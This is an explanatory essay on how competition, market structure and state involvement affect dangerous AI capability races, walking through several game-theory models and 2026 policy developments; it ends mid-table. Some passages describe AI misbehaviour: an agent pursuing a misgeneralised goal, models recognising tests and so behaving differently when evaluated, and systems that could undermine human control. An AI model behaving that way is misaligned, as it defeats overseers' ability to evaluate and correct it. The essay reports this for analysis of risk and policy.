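# How political economy and market structure affect the risk of dangerous AI capability races

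## The race to build powerful AI and the arrangements compared

A small number of organisations, most of them companies, compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Their systems write software, answer research questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Critics argue that this competition leads developers to accept more danger than they would if they could all decide together. The Swedish analyst German Bender was already raising this worry in *The global AI race* (Social Europe, 2023), written weeks after ChatGPT had made AI chatbots popular. He argued that the profit motive was driving companies to decisions "they probably should—and perhaps would prefer to—postpone".

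Bender's remedy was more regulation. Others would rely on courts and property rights, leave the market alone, or hand AI development to the state. Each arrangement gives AI developers different reasons to hurry or wait, and writers disagree about which makes a dangerous race most likely.

### Racing and ordinary competition

A capability race is a competition in which developers gain from reaching a more powerful AI system before their rivals, and in which moving faster leaves less time or fewer resources for safety. The contest incentive is the gain from arriving first, beyond the value of the technology itself. Companies can compete just as fiercely on price or quality without this incentive. For example, a company can win customers by selling a familiar grade of product at a lower price, which gives it no special reason to skip tests of what the product can do.

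The Chinese company DeepSeek competes largely in that ordinary way. In May 2026 a US government testing centre put its V4 Pro model about eight months behind the leading American ones, but found it cheaper than a comparable OpenAI model in five of seven tests, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. Kimi K3, from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, shows the other kind of competition. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world in July 2026, but by mid-September it was ninth, behind newer models from four American companies, according to the Associated Press's *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026). When a high rank lasts about two months, a developer that delays release for another month of testing loses much of its time near the top.

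The same company usually does both, and the balance can shift. The Decoder suggested that "good enough" models at low prices might come to attract more buyers than the best ones, which would weaken the contest incentive. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that he wanted cheaper and faster models but that "just being smarter is still the most important thing". That view may reflect a bet that smarter AI will speed up the building of its successors, which would cause an early lead to grow.

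### Two dangers

A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues unintended goals and that its developers cannot reliably stop. It need not be malicious or conscious. Developers train a modern model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its outputs score well, rather than by writing out its goals, so the model can learn the wrong goal. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

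That failure was harmless because the agent could do nothing else. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for a loss of control that would be extremely difficult or impossible to reverse: the system must be able to undermine human control, it must tend to do so, and someone must deploy it where it has the access to cause harm. Experts disagree widely about the odds. Some find even human extinction plausible, while others expect that systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior. Based on evidence up to December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems still lacked these capabilities but were improving. They also found that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so developers learn less from a short round of testing.

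Releasing a model with dangerous capabilities can cause harm even when the model works as intended, because the user it obeys may be a criminal or a hostile state. In April 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced that a preview of its Mythos model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The company withheld the model from general release and gave selected firms access so that they could repair their software first. Some people doubted that Mythos was so dangerous. Dean Ball, in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, replied that JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft had all thought the threat real enough to join the repair effort.

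Competition limits what such restraint can achieve. In *China's AI runs on American chips*, 80,000 Hours expected China to have a model as good as Mythos within months. Most Chinese companies also publish their best models as open weights, files that anyone can download and run. Nobody can recall these files, and users can remove their safeguards more easily than those of a model that stays on its maker's servers.

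### Externalities, public goods and Nash equilibrium

An externality is a harm or benefit to people who had no part in the decision that caused it, such as smoke from a factory. The hazard externality in AI is the danger that one developer's speed creates for others, so the developer does not factor it into its decisions.

A public good is something everyone can use whether or not they paid for it, and one person's use leaves no less for others. A published method for detecting dangerous behaviour in models is an example. Rivals can adopt it for free, so each developer has some reason to let another pay for the research.

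A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no participant can gain by changing only its own choice. Suppose two AI developers each decide whether to test thoroughly or hurry. If both test, each gets 3 points, and if both hurry, each gets 2. If only one hurries, that developer gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each developer gains one point by hurrying, whatever its rival does. The Nash equilibrium is therefore for both to hurry and get 2, even though each would get 3 if both tested.

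The result depends on the payoffs. If a developer that hurries while its rival tests gets 2 instead of 4, because a hurried system may harm its own maker, testing becomes the better reply to a rival that tests. Hurrying is still the better reply to a rival that hurries. The game then has two equilibria, one where both developers test and one where both hurry, and which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Much of the dispute in formal models of AI races is over which payoffs are more realistic.

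The report by Bengio and colleagues is the nearest thing to an official statement of the concern. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisory panel. Its list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States. Bengio and colleagues count market failure among four groups of obstacles to managing AI risk. Companies have less reason to pay for prevention when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and many of the harms fall on third parties. A company that holds a model back for more testing may also lose customers to a less cautious one. Bengio and colleagues apply the same reasoning to countries that fear others will not adopt comparable measures.

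The paper says only that competitive pressure "may" create these trade-offs, and it gives no estimate of how much danger the pressure adds. It also notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, though there is little evidence so far on whether these work in the long run. The paper is good support for the claim that the incentive exists, but it does not establish that the incentive is strong enough to outweigh a developer's own fear of an accident.

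### Who builds frontier AI in late 2026

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Nearly all frontier developers are companies that answer to shareholders. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also building their own models. China has dozens of developers, including technology giants such as Alibaba and ByteDance, startups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, and the food-delivery company Meituan.

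80,000 Hours estimates that Chinese AI developers trail American ones by six and a half months, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the gap may reach nine. ChinaTalk, in *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers could not learn from American models and methods as they appear.

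No publicly known frontier project belongs to a government. The US Department of Energy comes closest in ambition with its Genesis Mission, which applies AI to science, but its *Genesis Mission Models Team* fact sheet describes agents that run on top of American companies' models. The department is also developing an open-weight science model with the company Arcee, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models*. In the United Arab Emirates, a state research institute trains the Falcon models, which Computer Weekly's *UAE's TII challenges big tech dominance with open source Falcon AI models* ranks among the best open ones. Humain, which is backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, built its Arabic model on one from the Chinese company MiniMax, according to Liu (2026), *Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model*.

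A secret programme is possible, but companies hold most of the means to build a frontier model, since private owners have nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026).

### Five arrangements

The arrangements below run from least to most state control.

| Arrangement | Who decides what to build and release | What can hold a developer back |
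|---|---|---|
| Laissez-faire | Private developers | Customers, reputation and the general law; there are no AI-specific rules and there is little government direction |
| Libertarian property-rights order | Private developers | Courts that make developers answer for harm, or for risk they impose on others without consent |
| Regulated market | Private developers, within a regulator's limits | Compulsory tests, audits, licences or limits on speed |
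| State-directed market | Private developers, with the government steering by money, contracts and permissions | The government's priorities, which may favour speed or caution |
| Government-owned project | Officials | Ministers, legislatures and internal checks |

The last two rows cover state-led development. One route to the arrangement in the last row is nationalisation, the transfer of a developer, or of control over it, from private owners to the state. Proposals for nationalisation have multiplied in the United States. The rows are not ranked by safety, because courts can be strict, regulators can be lax, and officials who run their own project may hurry as much as any company.

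Real countries combine arrangements from different rows. American federal law looks close to laissez-faire. As of early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the three serious bills on frontier AI before it. A presidential order in June asked companies to give the government up to 30 days' early access to their strongest models but expressly disclaimed any licensing, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Yet that same month the government used export controls to shut down Anthropic's Fable 5, then the leading model, as Leicht (2026) recounts in *The Moonshot*.

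In October the heads of the largest companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside audits. President Trump called its standards "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. By December the White House had dates for carrying out the accord, with an outside auditor due at each company by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. One of the bills in Congress would require approval before any advanced model's release. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) remark in *The strongest AI bills yet* that it would in effect write the administration's existing practice into law. The government also planned to name more than two dozen "national champions" and help them sell abroad, Stan (2026) reported in *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic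 to be AI 'national champions'*. Because the government was so involved, the American record of 2026 is poor evidence about the effects of laissez-faire, good or bad.

China is closer to the state-directed row. The USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, describes "sustained state support" for the industry in *Two Loops* (2026). Zhang (2026) argues in *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty* that Beijing's investment in DeepSeek is meant to coordinate the company's products with the rest of the Chinese supply chain. Gul finds that Chinese companies still compete as hard with one another as with foreign companies.

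### Why "free market" and "libertarian" are different answers

Laissez-faire and libertarianism can have opposite effects on developers of hazardous technology, though people often use the terms interchangeably and doing so causes little harm on most questions of economic policy. Laissez-faire removes restraints on the developer. A libertarian order protects everyone's person and property, including those of people who never dealt with the developer, and that protection can restrain the developer.

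If an attacker used a newly released model to disable a hospital's computers, the hospital would have, under laissez-faire, whatever claim the general law already gives it. Bengio and colleagues are unsure whether existing liability law suits AI, since harm is hard to trace and responsibility is spread across many parties. Under a property-rights order, the hospital could argue that it never consented to bear this risk and that the developer owes it compensation. On a stricter reading, the developer would have needed to pay for the risk, or get consent to it, before any attack. Libertarians disagree over whether exposure to risk is a wrong before harm occurs, and over whether the developer or only the attacker should answer for the damage. A strict enough position on these questions could block a release that many regulators would allow.

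Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) places calls for control of AI in a long line of similar calls about earlier information technologies. One can accept that history and oppose state control but still ask what developers owe to third parties. The demand for compensation also appears in a regulatory bill. The SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues describe as the strongest of the three bills in Congress, would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

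### What a government can be

A government can play five roles in AI, so "the state" is also too coarse a term. It can own a project and develop the system itself, as the United Arab Emirates does with Falcon. It can fund others' work, as the White House did in July with more than $5 billion in commitments to the Genesis Mission (2026). It can be a customer, and a large customer has leverage. The US Department of Defense, for example, labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using the company's technology. It can regulate. And it can be a rival of other governments, with its own reasons to want AI developed quickly.

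*The Global Rise of Public AI* (2025) sorts national programmes similarly, from buying access to companies' tools, through research networks and state investment funds, to public systems that exist alongside private ones. Many countries combine several of these approaches.

A government may want a model delayed as a regulator but fear the delay as a rival to other countries. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House task force on AI, said in October that slowing down at home would not stop adversaries from advancing, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, favours a slower pace but has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, in a passage that Qian quotes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. By that argument, a lead of six or seven months would allow a delay of roughly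 that length at most. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, found nobody with a clear answer, and doubts that any lead would feel large enough.

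## Why competing companies may move faster than they would jointly choose

The case for thinking that competition makes AI development too fast rests on four premises:

1. Being first pays. This is the contest incentive.
2. Speed costs safety.
3. A catastrophe harms everyone, including the developers that took care.
4. No company can bind its rivals to slow down when it does.

If all four are true, a developer that hurries gets all the benefit of arriving earlier but bears only part of the added danger. It also cannot get its rivals to slow down by slowing down itself. Each developer therefore moves faster than they would all choose together, even if every executive is well informed and dislikes the result. The premises alone do not determine how much faster.

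### The first model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned this reasoning into a simple mathematical model that later work still builds on. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a weaker team can catch up by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

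A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. Here e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while one with e = 1 thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing to a rival, so it gains se/μ per unit of safety given up. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, so its expected loss per unit is 1/n. The gain and loss are equal at s = μ/(en). If μ is at least en, no team gains by cutting precautions, and every team chooses complete safety.

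In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The enmity between teams is e, and μ is the importance of ability relative to skipping precautions in deciding who wins. When μ and e are both 1, two teams each choose s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the two teams' enmity falls to 0.5, both choose complete safety and the chance of disaster falls to zero. A higher μ also makes the race safer, because skipping precautions then gives a team less of an advantage. Armstrong and colleagues thought that policy could do little about μ, which depends mostly on the technology, but that shared projects and trust could reduce enmity.

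Surprisingly, the danger in the model generally rises as the teams know more. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, the chance of disaster is zero if nobody knows any team's ability, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if everyone knows everything. A team that knows it is weak cuts precautions to compensate, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts them to stay ahead. At low enmity and low μ, full information can be safer than private information, but neither is ever safer than no information.

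Adding teams makes the race more dangerous when no team knows any team's ability, including its own, and also when every team knows the ability of all the others. When each team knows only its own ability, and ability matters a great deal to who wins, adding teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams cut precautions and the winner of a large field is rarely weak.

A large lead also removes the problem, since the leader can take every precaution and still win. In a draft bachelor's thesis, *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, Currie (2026) adds economic growth to the model and reaches the same conclusion.

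The model shows that the four premises are consistent with one another, but it cannot test them. Scoring each team as c − s assumes that precautions slow it down. Each team also chooses only once, without seeing or responding to the others' choices. Nobody has measured μ or e for real companies.

### The value of a month

The economist Gan (2026) tried to quantify the excess speed in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. His model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can do the engineering work of building AI models and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its computing power among research on more capable models, safety research and serving customers. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and the developer chooses a share for capability research that it keeps throughout the period.

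Using a capable model adds danger every month, and training a stronger one adds danger at each step up in capability. Safety knowledge grows with time and reduces both dangers. In Gan's baseline, a year of safety research cuts the danger at each later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. The cumulative hazard, H, is the total danger over the whole period, and an H of 1.39 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe.

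Slower research therefore has two opposite effects. Developers know more about safety by the time they reach each level of capability, but they also spend more months exposed to the risk at that level. The value of a month, V, is the net amount by which one more month of delay lowers H. A V of 1% means the month lowers H by 0.01. If V is 8.3% and the chance of catastrophe is 75%, a month's delay by every developer lowers that chance to about 73%.

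Now suppose that a common rule, meaning a limit that binds all competing developers at once, sets the same research share for everyone. Another month of delay lowers the hazard by V. It costs the developers r, their monthly discount rate, because their profits arrive a month later. Nobody's position in the race changes, since all of them arrive together. More delay is worthwhile as long as V is greater than r. In Gan's baseline V falls as development slows, so the developers' best common pace is the one at which

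V = r.

If one developer decides alone to delay, it lowers the total hazard by only V/N, because each of the N developers creates 1/N of that hazard. It still bears the full r and becomes less likely to win the prize that goes to the commercial leader.

Two numbers determine how much that last cost matters. The contest sensitivity, κ (kappa), is how strongly a head start improves a developer's odds of winning the prize. The prize share, π (here not the circle constant), is the prize as a fraction of the industry's total value, and the rest of that value goes to the developers whoever wins. When all developers are level, a month's delay costs one of them κ(N − 1)π/N of its expected value. It will therefore accept the delay only if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying by N gives the point at which racing developers stop slowing down:

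V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Gan's baseline has r = 0.25% a month, N = 3, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. Under a common rule, the developers accept any month of delay that lowers the hazard by at least 0.25%. In a race, the first term is 3 × 0.25% = 0.75%, and the second is 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 7.5%. A racing developer therefore accepts a month of delay only if it lowers the hazard by at least about 8.3%, which is 33 times the threshold under a common rule.

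Most of the difference comes from the prize, even though the model is far from winner-take-all. With κ at 0.075, a developer that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three are level. When all three are level, a month's delay lowers a developer's chance of winning by less than two percentage points. But because the prize is worth three times what a developer keeps if it loses, that drop reduces its expected value by 2.5%, ten times as much as discounting does.

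The results for three developers are as follows.

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

A research share of 0.06% is close to a halt, but developers still reach the end of the period because Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months. The last row matters if a country can delay only briefly before foreign rivals catch up, because a year's delay would achieve less than half of the possible reduction in risk.

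### How much of this is assumed

The 18 months and the 75% in the first row are inputs to the model, taken from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals by AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Its writers called themselves "highly uncertain" about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe, and offered the figures "for the sake of example". Gan also took the number of companies from the proposals, along with a 40% chance of catastrophe under strict regulation, which he used to work out how much safety research achieves in a month.

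The contest sensitivity, κ, has no independent support either, and nobody has measured it in a real market. Gan assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research. He calculated that a month is worth 8.3% at that pace, then chose the κ that would make developers spend half, which guaranteed the outcome of the race.

His finding is therefore conditional. If developers race this hard despite this much danger, impatience and the hazard externality cannot explain it, because together they account for only 0.75% of the 8.3%. Something else must make speed attractive, most obviously a prize for the leader. Halving the contest sensitivity would lengthen the race to 29 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to 49%. Doubling it would shorten the race to under 15 months and raise the chance to 81%.

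Gan also asked how much of the gap between the race and the common rule is due to the contest. The answer depends on which of two changes is made first. Removing the contest first, so that the prize no longer depends on speed, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12% and closes 91% of the gap. If each developer is first made to count all the hazard from its own research, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes only 39% of the original gap. The two estimates of the contest's share average 65%.

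Developers race partly because they compete for a prize and partly because they ignore some of the hazard they create, and these two forces multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of its hazard gives the prize, and every other private reason for speed, three times as much weight relative to that hazard. In the baseline, either force alone produces little racing, so weakening either one would greatly reduce it.

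The contest matters less if the danger is smaller. With a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, and κ refitted, the contest explains 69% of the gap if it is removed first and 20% if it is removed second. The average is 44%, so the hazard externality becomes the larger cause. The gap also shrinks, from 69 percentage points to 21. If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, no prize is needed to explain the race, because impatience and the hazard externality would be enough to push developers past the assumed speed. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risk estimates of 5 to 10%, although those estimates are not conditional on a full-speed race.

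More developers make each one race harder in the baseline, and complete, immediate publication of research findings would remove the incentive to race.

### Do the premises hold?

The evidence that being first pays is mixed. In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Albergotti (2026) doubts that spending billions on the race for the most capable model is the best way to sell AI. Dario Amodei says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. The blogger thezvi quotes this in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and replies that Anthropic does so only some of the time. If Amodei's account is right, a company can give up part of a lead and still prosper, which suggests that κ is modest at present.

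However, present sales are weak evidence about the later stages of the race. If an early lead grows because AI helps to build its successors, being a few months ahead could become far more valuable than it is now. Nobody can yet tell from a company's accounts whether this will happen.

Whether moving faster reduces safety depends on how developers would use the time gained by slowing down. In Gan's model, if developers learned nothing from safety research over time, V would be negative at every pace. Delay would only add months of exposure, and even a common rule would not slow anyone down. The model's assumption that developers do learn is plausible because researchers learn from studying existing models, but how much they learn in a month is one of the least certain numbers in the model.

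More safety research is also an imperfect substitute for a slower pace, because developers move faster when doing so is less dangerous. When Gan raised every developer's safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power, the racing developers increased their capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe fell from 75% to 54%, compared with 4% under a common rule with the same safety share.

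All the models describe a catastrophe that would ruin the company that caused it along with its rivals, as a rogue AI would if it took control from humanity. But if criminals use an AI model to attack hospitals, most of the damage falls on people outside the industry. Developers might then not want to slow down even if they could decide together, unless someone made them pay for the harm. Gan's common rule is based only on the developers' joint interest and leaves out customers' benefits from better AI and everyone else's losses in a catastrophe, so 69 months is not an estimate of the best pace for society.

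The explanation with the most direct support is that no company can bind its rivals. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach.

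In September 2026, Amodei warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom" and called for slower gains in capability. Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed the call. Yet the major companies kept investing heavily in more capable systems (Outlook India, *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*). Companies would behave this way whether each wanted a general slowdown but could not bring one about, or merely found it useful to sound responsible.

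Amodei's preferred solution is regulation, because it also covers companies that are "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, the American Conservative article that quotes him, objects that the rules would protect Anthropic and other established companies from newcomers. That may be a good reason to distrust the proposal or the people making it, but it does not show that companies can restrain one another without such rules.

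### When companies can stop without a rule

Companies that cannot sign a binding agreement might still restrain each other by threatening to resume the race. Gan's model excludes this possibility because each developer fixes its pace at the start. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can see what the other does and change speed at any moment.

In one model of two competing firms, safety research advances at a steady speed g, which is less than the firms' top speed of 1. There is no danger while both firms' capabilities stay within the level that safety research can handle. Once the leading firm passes that level, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, with α larger than β. The firms can race at top speed or "pace",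 which means advancing only as fast as safety research does.

The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single number that summarises the danger of racing forever from a safe start. If α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the critical values are (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.5 and (1 − g)α = 1.

- Below 0.5, the firms race, and permanent pacing cannot last. The extra growth in profits outweighs the danger, so racing for ever is worth more to both firms than pacing for ever.
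- Between 0.5 and 1, the firms may settle into either racing or pacing. Both would be better off pacing, but a firm that expects its rival to race does best by racing too.
- Above 1, pacing can last and unconditional racing cannot. A leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

The low-risk case does not fit the argument from the four premises, because both firms would be worse off if they agreed to pace, so they are not racing for lack of cooperation. The danger never falls while they race, so a disaster will eventually happen, but it is far enough away that firms which discount future profits accept it. If real companies are in this position, helping them coordinate will not slow them down, and only people outside the industry have a reason to want a slower pace.

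In the middle case, the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the effective hazard is 0.9 and one firm is slightly ahead. If the leader slows down and its rival responds by doing the same, both stay safe permanently. If the rival races regardless, the leader earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. That small loss is enough to rule out slowing down against a rival the leader does not trust. Faster safety research and more patient firms both make it easier to sustain slowing down.

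Secrecy makes pacing harder in this middle range. Companies use new models internally before releasing them, so a firm can speed up and build a lead before its rival notices. If the rival takes long enough to notice, the firm gains more from cheating than it loses in the race that follows. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators stationed inside companies could shorten this delay.

Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh found the opposite. The results differ because the competitors in the two models can use information differently. Armstrong's teams make a single choice, so they can use it only to judge how much safety to give up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can match a rival's restraint or acceleration, which requires seeing what the rival does. Real companies update their plans constantly, so Fudenberg and Koh's model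 is closer to their situation on this point.

*Racing to Ruin* looks at a race in which firms cannot restart once they stop, and the danger comes from developing new technology rather than from having it. When the danger is high compared with the profit from going further, each firm wants to stop if the other does, a problem Fudenberg and Koh describe as "coordination, not competition." The race can end before disaster if each firm sees the other's decision immediately, but if they find out slowly, both may continue until disaster strikes.

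Trust matters as well as information. In one version of the model, a firm suspects that its rival may never stop. If the suspicion is strong, two sensible firms race until the disaster comes. At moderate levels of trust, quicker detection can make matters worse at first, because each firm is tempted to wait for the other to stop.

These results assume that both firms know the danger and agree about it, but real developers disagree widely. One company may believe that it is in the low-risk case while its rival believes that restraint would benefit them both. The rival's threat to race again would then do little to restrain the first company, which wants to race anyway.

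### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

People often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, the standard name for a game like the one described earlier, in which each developer gains by hurrying no matter what its rival does. Critics reply that this leaves out the danger to the developer that hurries, since a developer that expects the race to end in ruin has no reason to want to win it.

Suppose a developer's payoff is 1 if it wins, −1 if it loses to a rival's safe AI, and −4 if there is ruin. If both developers stop, each gets 0. If both race, each is equally likely to win. Any developer that races has a chance p of causing ruin. If its rival has stopped, a developer that races gets 1 with probability 1 − p and −4 with probability p, which is better than stopping only if p is below 20%. The game is a prisoner's dilemma below that level, but above it a developer does best to stop if its rival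 stops.

When one developer is racing, its rival's best response depends on whether a second racer adds to the danger. Suppose only the winner's system can cause ruin and both developers are equally careful. Dropping out then gives up a developer's chance of winning without reducing the danger, so each will keep racing if the other does, however high the probability of ruin (p). When p is above 20%, it is stable for both to race or for both to stop, and even a developer that expects ruin has no reason to stop alone.

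If instead each racing developer adds its own separate chance of ruin, dropping out makes everyone safer. With the payoffs above, a developer then prefers to stop, whatever its rival does, once p exceeds 25%. The critics' strongest claim, that fear of ruin can be reason enough to stop alone, therefore holds only if the developer believes both that the danger is high and that its own participation adds to it.

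Beliefs about second place matter just as much. If a developer expects the winner to dominate it, and so counts a rival's safe success as a loss of 3 instead of 1, the 25% threshold rises to 67%. If it counts second place as no loss, the threshold falls to 11%. The 20% threshold doesn't change in either case, because nobody can come second to a rival that has stopped. Fear of losing therefore gives a developer no extra reason to race against a rival that has verifiably stopped, but a much stronger reason to race against one that might not have.

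Amodei illustrates the fear of coming second when he writes that not building AI may place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". A developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals has a further reason to continue, because it believes dropping out would raise the chance of disaster.

How much a developer stands to lose from ruin depends on whose losses it counts. A company that cares only about profit can lose no more than its own value, and Gan models developers this way. In his baseline, each one would speed up again if the others kept to the common pace, even though racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Executives who count their own lives, or everyone's, have far more to lose. With a 5% chance of ruin, for example, a developer prefers to stop alongside its rival if ruin is more than 19 times as bad as winning is good. That threshold is hard to reach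 if only the company's finances count, but easy for someone who takes human extinction seriously. Fudenberg and Koh also note that firms would find it easier to hold back if they counted society's losses as well as their own.

In January, Hassabis said he would favour a pause if every competitor paused. His answer fits the game with two stable outcomes better than a prisoner's dilemma, in which a player would still hurry after its rivals had stopped. But the question was hypothetical, and no frontier developer has yet had to decide what to do after all its rivals had verifiably stopped.

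The two games need different remedies. In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to slow down has to be backed by a penalty, because each company would gain by breaking its promise. In the game with two stable outcomes, reliable proof that the others have slowed down may be enough. The difference is smaller when companies interact repeatedly, since they can punish a broken promise later. The AI Futures Project suggests that risk assessments trusted by every company could let them slow down together in small steps, but calls such an arrangement "very fragile", because one company's defection could set all of them racing again.

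## How the number of developers and what they share change the race

Gan's baseline has three developers, and Fudenberg and Koh's models have two. Governments can change the real number by blocking or allowing mergers, breaking up companies, or subsidizing new ones. Whether fewer developers would be safer depends on what else changes. For example, two companies that merge also pool their computing power, and developers in a small field can watch one another more easily. Economists who vary these factors separately have reached different and sometimes opposite answers.

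### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, hold the industry's total resources fixed and vary how many firms share them. Each firm divides its share between speed and safety. Speed raises its chance of being first to build AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Safety lowers the chance that the firm's AGI causes a catastrophe, but delays its arrival. The economists find that splitting the same resources among more firms shifts them from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

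A much simpler game than theirs shows why. Suppose that a developer's chance of winning equals its share of all spending on speed, and that its chance of avoiding doom if it wins equals the fraction of its budget that it spends on safety. A safe win is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0. If there are two equal developers, one that spends 1% more on speed raises its chance of winning by about 0.5%. If there are five, the same increase raises its chance by about 0.8%, because its extra spending raises the total by a smaller proportion. Developers therefore spend 33% of their budgets on speed when there are two of them, 40% when there are three and 44% when there are five, and in this game those percentages are also the chance of doom.

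Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size above which firms keep racing even though the expected loss from doom is larger than the expected gain. Below that size, a firm that reaches AGI can expect to gain from doing so.

A firm that drops out gives up its chance of winning without reducing the danger, as in the earlier game where only the winner's system can cause ruin. In a summary from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda says that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

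Two rivals may be enough to trap each other in a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which rivals deploy AGI early even though they expect to lose by doing so. In that model, greater danger does not deter them, and it widens the gap between the point at which they deploy and the point that would be best for society.

Each firm's resources have a separate effect. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it lowers the risk of doom if the market is below the critical size and raises it if the market is above. Below that size, a richer firm can invest in more safety as well as more speed, and it wants the safety because it is protecting a valuable prize. The effect probably reverses above that size because more resources bring the end of the race nearer. Firms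 that expect a good outcome then have more to lose by rushing, while firms that expect a bad one have less reason to wait and see winning first as their best hope.

Limits on chips are a common proposal for slowing AI. On this account, they would delay AGI in any market but could also make it more dangerous in a market with few firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. That advice is hard to apply because nobody has measured the critical size for the real industry, and subsidizing firms in a market above that size would add to the danger.

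### Developers that bring their own computing power

The experiment with a fixed pool resembles breaking up a company. Gan's experiment is more like a new company entering the market, because each added developer brings its own computing power without reducing its rivals'.

Each additional developer increases the pressure to hurry in two ways. Every developer creates a smaller share of the total danger and so ignores more of it, and each has one more rival from which it can take the prize. As the number of developers grows, a month's delay must therefore meet a higher threshold before they accept it.

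| Developers | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe | Threshold if total danger is fixed | Threshold if each developer's danger is fixed |
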